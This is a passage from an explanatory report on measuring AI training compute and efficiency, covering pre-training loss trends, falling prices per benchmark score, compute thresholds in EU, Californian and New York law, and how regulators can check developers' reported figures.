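| Pre-training and post-training | 10.5 | 10 | −5% |
| The same, plus synthetic data and teacher's outputs | 11 | 14 | +27% |

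OpenAI has not published figures that show which row describes GPT-5. Epoch AI had to estimate the compute for both runs, and a factor-of-three uncertainty in each estimate could change the order of the two models.

At the end of 2026, more is known about pre-training results than about compute. In November, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 base models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that newer models have gone below 0.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the data. In this fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the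 earlier pace, the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have taken more than three and a half years.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the same data as evidence that pre-training still brings improvements. To explain the bend, gw (2026), in the forum post *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity within a few months. The post presents this as the default explanation that alternatives would have to improve on, but does not claim to have proved it. The explanation fits both the earlier estimate of a smaller run for GPT-5 and the steep fall in loss afterwards.

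The loss figures don't reveal how much compute OpenAI used. Better data or methods can also lower the loss, and so can training text that more closely resembles the company's code. Other evidence about compute points in different directions:

- Poleg, in *Frontier training compute*, charts the largest estimated run to date from Epoch AI's database, and finds exponential growth up to August 2026. A record can only rise or stay level, so this kind of chart would hide a smaller successor such as GPT-5.
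- Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. This includes the cost of serving users and running experiments.
- Anthropic has said that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ in early 2023, three and a half years of fivefold growth would have brought the largest runs to almost 6 × 10²⁷.

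Anthropic's statement is the strongest sign that typical frontier runs have fallen behind the old trend, because it includes post-training and comes from a company that knows the figures. However, it does not cover the company's largest models, and the estimate for GPT-4 is speculative. OpenAI's pre-training most likely stalled and then recovered in 2026. It is unknown whether the industry's largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year, because their developers do not publish the totals.

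### The falling price of a score

Prices avoid many of these counting problems because a user pays for all the tokens in a long answer, however the developer trained the model. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

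The average covers a wide range of rates. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. They also fell fastest just after a score was first reached, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. An average with a larger share of recently reached scores would therefore be higher, even if the prices were the same.

Other studies get different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites a study that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. The fitting method can matter as much as the data. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks*, a forum post, fits one set of coding results in three ways and finds that the cost halves every 2.43, 1.41 or 1.03 months, which is a fall of about 31-fold, 365-fold or 3,200-fold a year. The coding data are too few and too scattered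 to show much more than that costs fell quickly.

Cheaper computation cannot explain most of the 13-fold fall. Barnett cites a gain of about 1.3-fold a year in the training speed that a dollar of hardware buys, which leaves a factor of 10 unexplained. Chips may have improved more for running models than this training figure suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, because memory and the connections between chips also affect how fast a model can run.

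Price can also differ from cost. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium while it is the only one to offer a given level of performance, so part of the early fall in price may be the loss of that premium. One reader of their article points out that investors cover AI companies' losses, which would make some prices lower than the cost of the service. Another notes that getting finished work also means paying for failed attempts and for people to check the results, and expects that total cost to fall much more slowly.

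Prices per answer also don't show how much training cost. In the earlier example, the 8-billion-parameter model needs about a sixth as much arithmetic per token as the 50-billion-parameter one, so a developer could charge about a sixth as much. A price series would then show a sixfold improvement, even though training the smaller model took 2.4 times as much compute. The price of reaching an old score can also fall while costs at the frontier rise, and *The Price of Progress* attributes part of the recent rise in scores to models that cost more to run.

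### Conclusions that hold under every count

Better methods have reduced the compute needed to match older models. The strongest evidence comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers trained old and new recipes themselves and counted compute the same way for both, so changes in how much compute goes uncounted cannot explain the gain. Even at Gundlach and colleagues' smallest scale, the gain was 20-fold over ten years, or 1.35-fold a year. Estimates from released models are higher, and they would still show progress if reporting had changed sharply. If developers had gone from counting 95% of their compute to counting 23% within two years, a measured gain of 4-fold a year would still leave a true gain of 2-fold. The evidence does not support a precise yearly rate, because the estimate changes with the scale, the baseline and the measure of performance.

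The price of reaching an established score has also fallen by at least threefold a year under every method in the estimates above. This is the price users pay, and its fall doesn't show how much of the saving came from better methods.

Finally, models have improved in ways pre-training measures do not capture. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their scores on Epoch AI's index still rose over time, at about half the rate of the best open models' scores (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar for code, web pages and a mixture of text, and it does not depend on counts of parameters, tokens or FLOP. It may not carry over to closed models, but the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 suggests a similar effect. Neither result separates better post-training from longer answers, so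 even a complete total of a developer's training compute could not account for all of the improvement.

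## Compute thresholds in law

Researchers can report an uncertain compute total as a range, but a law with a compute threshold requires each model to be classified as above or below it. At the end of 2026, the main thresholds are 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ FLOP in California. New York's law, which also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, takes effect in January 2027.

| Threshold | Status in early December 2026 | What it triggers |
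|---|---|---|
| EU, 10²³ FLOP plus a condition on outputs | in use as an indicator | documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| EU, 10²⁵ FLOP | in force, with fines since August 2026 | notification, risk assessment, testing, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| US executive order of 2023, 10²⁶ operations | revoked in January 2025 | reports to the federal government |
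| California's SB 53, 10²⁶ operations | in force since January 2026 | transparency and incident reports, with further duties for large companies |
| New York's RAISE Act, 10²⁶ operations | takes effect in January 2027 | similar duties, with faster incident reports |

### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform, without giving a number. The European Commission's guidelines add an indicator, which a model meets if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose these outputs because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because image and video generators can serve many purposes.

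The indicator can be overridden in either direction. A speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP meets both conditions, but the guidelines exclude it because it does one narrow task. A chess or weather model with the same compute fails the condition on outputs. A model below 10²³ FLOP can still qualify if it is exceptionally versatile. A developer whose compute total depends on how it is counted, as with Qwen3-0.6B, can therefore also use what the model does to argue whether it qualifies.

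### The presumption of systemic risk

The Act itself sets the higher threshold. Under Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Act defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models".

The article's only guidance on what to count is the word "cumulative". Recital 111 adds that the total covers "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning.

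This wording leaves open whether a teacher model's training counts. A developer may train a private teacher to make the student more capable, so a broad reading would include that training. The Commission's guidelines exempt it, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. If a student's own total is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its teacher took 2 × 10²⁵ to train, the student is at half the threshold under the guidelines and two and a half times the threshold under the broad reading.

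A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because companies allocate compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins. The notice gives the total to two significant figures and explains the method. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting compute, even after release, because the guidelines treat its later work on a model as part of the same model. Further reinforcement learning could therefore take a model over the threshold months after launch.

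Above the threshold, the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act's exemptions for models released under an open licence do not apply above the threshold. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission.

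### Contesting the presumption, and designation below the line

A provider can use benchmark results or forecasts from scaling laws to argue in its notice that its model does not match the most advanced ones. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties apply while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on safeguards to make this argument, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control.

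The Commission also considers how far the compute total exceeds the threshold. The group of "most advanced" models changes over time, so the provider of a new model at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP has a better case in 2026 than it would have had in 2023, when GPT-4 was released with an estimated training compute of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. DeepSeek-V3 shows why this power is useful. Its training compute was only a third of the threshold, but it outperformed Llama 3.1 405B, which is well above the threshold, on many tests. Six months after a designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

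### The one-third rule

Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission made the limit relative because training a larger model on the same additional text takes more compute.

If the company does not know the original total and cannot estimate it, a fixed limit applies instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it does not. Missing information can make the limit much lower:

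| Original model | Estimated training compute | Limit if the total is known | Limit if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.7 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

If someone modifying a model the size of xAI's Grok-3 could not work out the model's total training compute, the limit would be 46 times lower. An original developer that keeps this figure secret therefore shifts a legal burden onto its customers.

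A company that becomes a provider in this way generally has to document only its own changes. If the original model poses systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties.

The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly, but smaller ones can too. DeepSeek's R1-Zero rose from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024 during reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI estimates took a fifth as much compute as pre-training. If another company had made the same improvement to DeepSeek's base model, its modification would have stayed below the one-third limit.

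The rule also leaves a gap near 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an unrelated company modifies it using another 2 × 10²⁴. The finished model's cumulative compute is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the modification used only 22% as much compute as the original training. On a plain reading of the guidelines, the second company is not a provider, and the first has not crossed the threshold. The Commission would have to rely on its power to designate.

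### The American definitions

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" to train. According to Epoch AI, this total included pre-training and post-training but not the generation of synthetic data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have kept its threshold.

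California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more compute than that threshold. The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" the developer makes to an earlier model. A developer therefore cannot avoid the law by splitting one project into a base model and later upgrades.

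SB 53's definition does not mention distillation, synthetic data or the recomputation of activations. A training run estimated with the 6ND rule at 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations is below the 10²⁶ threshold. The total rises to 1.06 × 10²⁶ if the developer adds private synthetic data that took a quarter as much compute to generate, roughly the proportion for Microsoft's phi-4. Full recomputation alone would raise it to 1.13 × 10²⁶. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, excludes recomputation, but the statute does not refer to the Forum's rules. SB 53 expressly includes integer operations, so it is clearer than the AI Act on this point, which would matter if developers began to train with integers instead of floating-point numbers.

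California also differs from the EU in how it treats companies that modify another firm's model. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and adds 6 × 10²⁵. In the EU, it would become a provider because its modification used 40% as much compute as the original training. In California, a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the law's threshold. This company used only 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so it appears to fall outside the law.

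All frontier developers in California must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The transparency report must include details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The law uses training compute to decide which developers it covers, but does not require them to publish it.

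New York's definition, in New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), is almost word for word the same. The version the legislature first passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered models above 10²⁶ operations only if their final training run cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered any model distilled from such a model if the distilled model's own training cost more than $5 million.

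At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, $100 million would buy 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the cheapest runs just above the compute threshold would have been exempt. The distillation clause would have covered much smaller runs, because $5 million would buy only about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both dollar limits would also have allowed more compute each year as chips became cheaper.

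The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops the first version's cost limits and distillation clause. If a company trained a private teacher model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and released a student model whose own training took 8 × 10²⁵, the student would have been a frontier model under the first version. Under the final version, the student is a frontier model only if the teacher's compute counts towards the student's total, and nothing in the text suggests that it does. The company would still have duties if it used the teacher internally, because the teacher is itself a frontier model.

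The final version of New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. It also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that large developers must register by 1 January 2027, and that an Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027. A proposed second version of the RAISE Act would add independent audits and could limit the computing resources companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

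California and New York will update their rules differently. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify it. The legislature then decides. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's regulators can make rules themselves, which could settle the definitions faster.

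### Models near the lines

Epoch AI's latest count lists 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. The count stops in mid-2025, so the number is certainly higher now. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not confidently rule them out. It rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and gives no figure for eight models.

Six of the 33 models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵, so a convention that cut every total by a fifth would remove them from the list. Counting each multiply-and-add pair as one operation would remove nine. Inflection AI reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ for Inflection-2. The Act applies to totals "greater than" that amount, so two significant figures are not enough to tell whether Inflection-2 exceeds it.

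The next table shows how a change of convention or an error in an estimate would affect some models near the thresholds. It adds DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is too recent for Epoch AI's list.

| Model | Estimate, FLOP | Line | Change | New total, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | full recomputation included | 1.05 × 10²⁵, now above |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pre-training | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | post-training adds 5% | 1.02 × 10²⁵, now above |
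| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | chip rental cost 15% more than assumed | 9.6 × 10²⁴, now below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | multiply-and-add counted once | 1.9 × 10²⁵, still above |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | estimate too low by a factor of 2.2 | 1.4 × 10²⁶, now above |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | low end of Epoch AI's range | 5 × 10²⁵, now below |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | multiply-and-add counted once | 2.3 × 10²⁶, still above |

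The factor of 2.2 for GPT-4.5 is the average error Epoch AI found when it tested benchmark-based estimates on models with known compute. In that test, the estimate for Qwen2.5-72B was 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost twice the true figure. A regulator relying on that estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold.

The effect of a miscount depends on whether the developer already has a model clearly above 10²⁶ operations. If it does, it needs a framework under SB 53 anyway, and how it counts compute for its next model determines only whether the framework must cover that model too. If its largest model is near the threshold, how it counts compute determines whether the law applies to it at all.

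### Is compute a good enough filter?

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds only as an easy first filter, to be followed by closer examination to determine what each model needs. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is too poor a guide to risk even for that. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her view that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always bring more risk. That relationship changes as developers find ways to improve a model during use.

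Epoch AI's test of benchmark-based estimates shows roughly how loose the relationship is. If scores predict compute only to within a factor of 2.2 on average, compute cannot rank models that are close together. Any model between about 5 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could plausibly belong on the other side of the EU's line. But a factor of 2.2 is small compared with the thousandfold gap between 10²³ and 10²⁶, so compute can still separate typical small models from typical frontier ones. However, the test used benchmark scores, while Hooker's objection is about risk, which is harder to measure.

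When a compute threshold covers a harmless model, the company has some extra paperwork and, in the EU, a right to contest the classification. But if the threshold misses a dangerous model, the law doesn't apply to it unless there is another way to cover it. The EU can do this by designating the model, while SB 53 has no equivalent. Its preamble does acknowledge that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might need further legislation.

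The 2025 essay by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind makes a different criticism, that lawmakers can no longer keep up by adjusting the number from time to time. That would work if better pre-training methods were the only change, the writers argue, but distillation, reward models and reasoning training each add a different amount of capability per operation, and nobody knows how they interact.

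The writers still see some value in thresholds, because companies allocate training compute in advance, regulators can audit it afterwards, and the figure is comparable between companies. The writers also expect the most capable models to keep coming from the largest compute budgets. Their suggestions include adding capability tests and regulating particular applications or whole organisations. The $500 million revenue test in California and New York goes partly towards regulating organisations, because the heaviest duties depend on the company as well as the model.

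Ansari adds that current thresholds ignore inference compute. The paper reviews the AI Act, the revoked American order and a British code of practice, and finds that none of them ties any obligation to inference. The definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which the paper does not cover, also count only training compute.

Ansari cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a highly capable model below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model, or use more compute for each answer. The EU's cumulative total and SB 53's reference to a "preceding foundation model" address much of the first three. None of the definitions covers the fourth, because it needs no additional training.

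How much a developer could gain this way is uncertain. Ansari suggests that enough inference might reduce the training compute needed for a capability from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁴, but this hundredfold saving is only an illustration. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of at most tenfold for the move to reasoning models. A tenfold saving would still bring a model from just under 10²⁶ FLOP to just under 10²⁵.

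Training compute determines which models the laws cover, but the duties that follow extend to how those models are used after training. The EU requires providers to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, and large developers in California must regularly report their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The remaining gap is that a model below the compute threshold can gain capability from inference without ever reaching it.

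Inference compute would be difficult to use as a trigger because the amount is not fixed at release, anyone can run a downloaded model, and counting it could mean monitoring users' queries. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Fifteen are supported by existing commercial technology, but none would be adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Ansari still regards training compute thresholds as a useful first screen, a position close to Heim and Koessler's.

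### Revising the EU's threshold

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". France and Germany have pressed for a revision, and the Commission listed a review among its 2026 priorities, but as of April it had not committed to a change. In May, the EU adopted a regulation amending the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the regulation was meant to fix problems such as missing technical standards and delays in national governance. In September, Ansari still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force.

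A fixed threshold covers more models every year, which is one reason to raise it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. If the EU had used a threshold of 10²⁶ in mid-2025, it would have covered only two of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch AI's list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

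Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If it is meant to single out the largest training runs, it has to rise as they grow. At fivefold growth a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024, when the Act entered into force, would correspond to about 4 × 10²⁶ by December 2026, although runs may not have kept growing that fast. A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of capability has to fall as methods improve. With efficiency gains of two- to fourfold a year, the equivalent would now be between 4 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

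The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which supports raising the threshold. But a model does not become less dangerous because a more capable one appears. Someone worried about a specific ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, would have reason to prefer the lower threshold.

The Commission can also change which models are covered without amending the threshold, because the counting rules are in guidelines that it can revise by itself. Amending the threshold takes a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block. If revised guidelines counted the teacher's training in the earlier hypothetical project with a private teacher, the cumulative total would rise from 10.5 × 10²⁴ to 30.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For that developer, the revision would have the same effect as cutting the threshold to about a third of its current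 value.

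## Which measures resist strategic reporting

The same developer can have reasons to report low figures for some measures and high figures for others. A low figure for training compute makes a company look efficient and can keep a model out of a legal category, while a large number of chips or parameters suggests strength to investors and customers.

### Selective reporting and suspected gaming

DeepSeek's figure of under $6 million for V3 is the best-known low figure for training cost. People who repeated it as the cost of the whole project left out DeepSeek's caveat that it covered only part of that cost.

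xAI gave a high figure too early. In January 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, announced that the company's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis had reached one gigawatt. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that a satellite image showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* had counted 119 chillers there in August 2025, or roughly 200 megawatts, enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At that ratio, 350 megawatts would cool about 190,000 chips, a third of the 550,000 in the claim. The site did grow. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts its computing equipment at 946 megawatts in August 2026, which comes to about 1.2 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads.

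Developers also choose the measure that suits them. Google chose total parameters for Gemma 4 31B, and DeepSeek chose active parameters for V3.

None of these cases involved a legal duty. The gaming of compute thresholds is so far mostly a prediction, and there appears to be no confirmed public case of a developer changing its count to avoid a duty. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* warns that thresholds could encourage developers to game them instead of addressing risks, though Cohere builds models and has an interest in the rules. Casper and colleagues expect "creative compliance" if counting standards are loose. Erben and colleagues say that if regulators review a threshold on fixed dates, companies could time their projects and disclosures around the reviews.

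Nobody appears to have published a test of whether AI models cluster just below a threshold. Economists look for this pattern in other fields. *Density Discontinuity Regression* (2025) describes the usual sign of avoidance, a sudden change in the number of cases at the threshold. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026), a study of public contracts in Colombia, groups contracts by value into bins 1% of the threshold wide, fits a smooth curve to the bins away from the threshold, and compares the bins near it with that curve. Because people also like round numbers, the study uses thresholds that differ between agencies and years. A cluster caused by the rule should move with the threshold, unlike one caused by rounding.

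The same test would not work on today's AI data. A 1% bin at the EU's line of 10²⁵ FLOP is 10²³ FLOP wide, but Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which would hide any cluster. Epoch AI searched for models above the line, so its list of 33 can't be used to count those just below it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) models the distribution of releases by training compute, which could supply the smooth curve, but it also relies mainly on Epoch AI's estimates. A developer might also choose 10²⁵ FLOP as a budget because it is a round number.

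DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training compute is 3% below the EU's threshold. This is weak grounds for suspicion, because one model can't show that models cluster just below the threshold, and the figure leaves out post-training compute.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone who downloads an open model can count its parameters and work out from its architecture how many are active for each token. They can also measure its memory use and speed, and run their own tests. But they cannot tell from the weights how many tokens the developer trained it on, so any estimate of its training compute relies partly on the developer's word. Outsiders can pay to use and test a closed model, but they cannot see what is running behind the service.

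A provider might report too little compute for a training run it has declared, or it might not declare a run at all. Erben and colleagues treat these as separate problems.

A regulator can check a declared run by comparing the architecture estimate with the hardware estimate. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. This limit is loose because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A provider that used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could report 9 × 10²⁴, below the EU's threshold, and the comparison would not flag it. A large gap also does not prove dishonesty, since Model H's tenfold gap may have an innocent explanation.

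Electricity use gives another estimate of compute. The AI Act requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, from which a regulator could work out chip-hours. Reflection's Beam took about 3.2 million chip-hours, or nearly 6 million kilowatt-hours at the 1.8 kilowatts per chip that SemiAnalysis's figures imply for a similar Nvidia chip. The regulator would still need to know the utilisation to convert chip-hours into compute, and assuming a typical 40% for Beam would nearly triple its compute total.

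If the model provider supplies all these figures, false but consistent ones would pass a consistency check. Cloud companies keep separate records for billing, which show how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and how the chips were connected. Tens of thousands of chips on one fast network for weeks suggest a large training run, and the rental hours set an upper limit on its size.

Cloud records have gaps as well. A developer can split its work among several providers, and some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments' help to demand the records. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could instead volunteer the records as proof of compliance.

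To find undeclared training runs, regulators need to know who has enough chips to carry them out. They could require cloud companies to identify large customers, as banks must, or require chip makers to disclose large sales. A US executive order, since revoked, made companies report computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Even this rule depends on how peak performance is counted. Reaching the threshold takes about 101,000 Nvidia H100s at their ordinary 16-bit peak, but only about 25,000 at the advertised 8-bit peak with sparsity.

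Companies' public boasts about their hardware can help regulators. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, which at 40% utilisation could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 20 hours. The announcement shows that Meta could easily cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, but not that any particular model did.

Satellite images provide a check that doesn't depend on what a company reports. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains how researchers measure chillers and cooling towers to infer a site's power, then compare the result with permits and company statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images because permits and company publications are not reliable enough alone. But a site's power doesn't show who is training what, because several companies can use the same site, as Anthropic,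 Cursor and SpaceXAI do with Colossus 2.

A regulator could also infer compute from a model's test scores. In Epoch AI's test of this method, the 90% interval for the error ran from a factor of 1.1 to 5.0. The method estimated DeepSeek-V2's compute at 4.6 times the true total. A regulator could therefore use scores to detect that a developer had left out most of a very large run, but not to settle a case near a threshold.

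Employees can report violations in both declared and undeclared runs, and the AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to them. Chips could also log their own activity for inspectors in both kinds of run, but Erben and colleagues write that the technology isn't ready and would need worldwide cooperation. In a small 2026 experiment on two older Nvidia chips, an estimator that used signals such as power draw had a median error of 10.4% on ordinary training workloads and about 25% on workloads designed to mislead it.

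### When a different cost measure reverses the ranking

A figure can be accurate and easy to check but still measure the wrong aspect of efficiency. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) warns that researchers often report one or two efficiency measures and assume the rest would agree.

One of their cases is an image model called ViT-Base, which cuts each picture into square patches and processes each patch much as a language model processes a token. Smaller patches mean more of them, and so more arithmetic, but they barely change the number of parameters:

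| Patch size | Items to process | Parameters | Billion FLOP per image | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 785 | 86.5 million | 78.54 | 7.17 |
| 32 × 32 | 50 | 88.2 million | 4.42 | 0.39 |

The model with larger patches has 2% more parameters, but it requires one-eighteenth of the arithmetic and runs 18 times as fast.

The study calls parameter count the most misleading measure to use alone. It also describes a language model that reads individual bytes and so needs almost no embedding table. To make the comparison with an ordinary model fair, its developers added layers until the parameter counts matched. This made the model much slower, because the parameters in the added layers are used in arithmetic, while those in an embedding table are mostly just looked up.

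FLOP can mislead as well. *The Framework Tax* (2023) points out that a chip can perform some operations in parallel much more easily than others, so two models with equal FLOP can run at different speeds.

AI companies list a price per million tokens, but reasoning models differ greatly in how many tokens they use. *The Price of Thinking* (Chen et al., 2026) found that ranking models by list price gave the wrong order of actual cost in roughly a third of 336 comparisons. Suppose one model charges $2 per million tokens and uses 40,000 on a task, while another charges $8 and uses 5,000. The first costs 8 cents for the task and the second costs 4 cents, even though the second model's list price is four times as high.

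Even the number of tokens does not determine the cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the tokens a coding agent used at low reasoning effort. Generated text made up 3.6% of the tokens but 53.6% of the cost, while text the system had already processed and stored made up 89.9% of the tokens and 26.8% of the cost.

### Nine measures compared

The table compares the measures on four criteria: whether each has one clear definition, whether outsiders can check it, how hard it is to shift the number without changing the model, and how closely the number tracks capability.

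| Measure | One clear definition | Outside checking | Difficulty of shifting the number | Link to capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Fairly clear, but developers treat lookup tables and extra modules differently | Easy for open models, very hard for closed ones | Low, since "effective" counts can halve it | Weak across designs, better for factual recall |
| Active parameters | Unclear, with at least three conventions | Easy for open models, rough guess from speed for closed ones | Low, by changing convention | Moderate among similar models |
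| Training tokens | Unclear, because of tokenizers and repeated text | Hard even for open models | Low, by counting unique or repeated tokens | Weak without model size and data quality |
| Training FLOP | Clear for the arithmetic, unclear for which activities count | Partial, through chip-hours, power and cloud bills | Low for the accounting, high for a fixed list of activities | Moderate over large gaps, weak over small ones |
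| Development cost | Unclear, because of research, staff and owned chips | Partial, through invoices and audited accounts | Low, by moving costs between projects | Weak, since prices and methods differ |
| Memory and speed on fixed hardware | Clear once the tester fixes the software, precision and batch size | Easy for open models, not possible for closed ones | High if an outsider runs the test | Almost none, since it measures running cost |
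| Price per task | Clear once the tester fixes the tasks and settings | Easy, since anyone can buy the service | Low, because the seller sets the price | Indirect, only at a fixed success rate |
| Effective compute | Unclear, because it depends on a reference model and test | Hard, since it needs details of the methods | Low, by choosing a favourable reference | As strong as the chosen test |
| Composite benchmark score | Fairly clear for a published set of tests | Good if outsiders run the tests | Medium, through leaked questions and large inference budgets | Strongest of the nine, though not a measure of risk |

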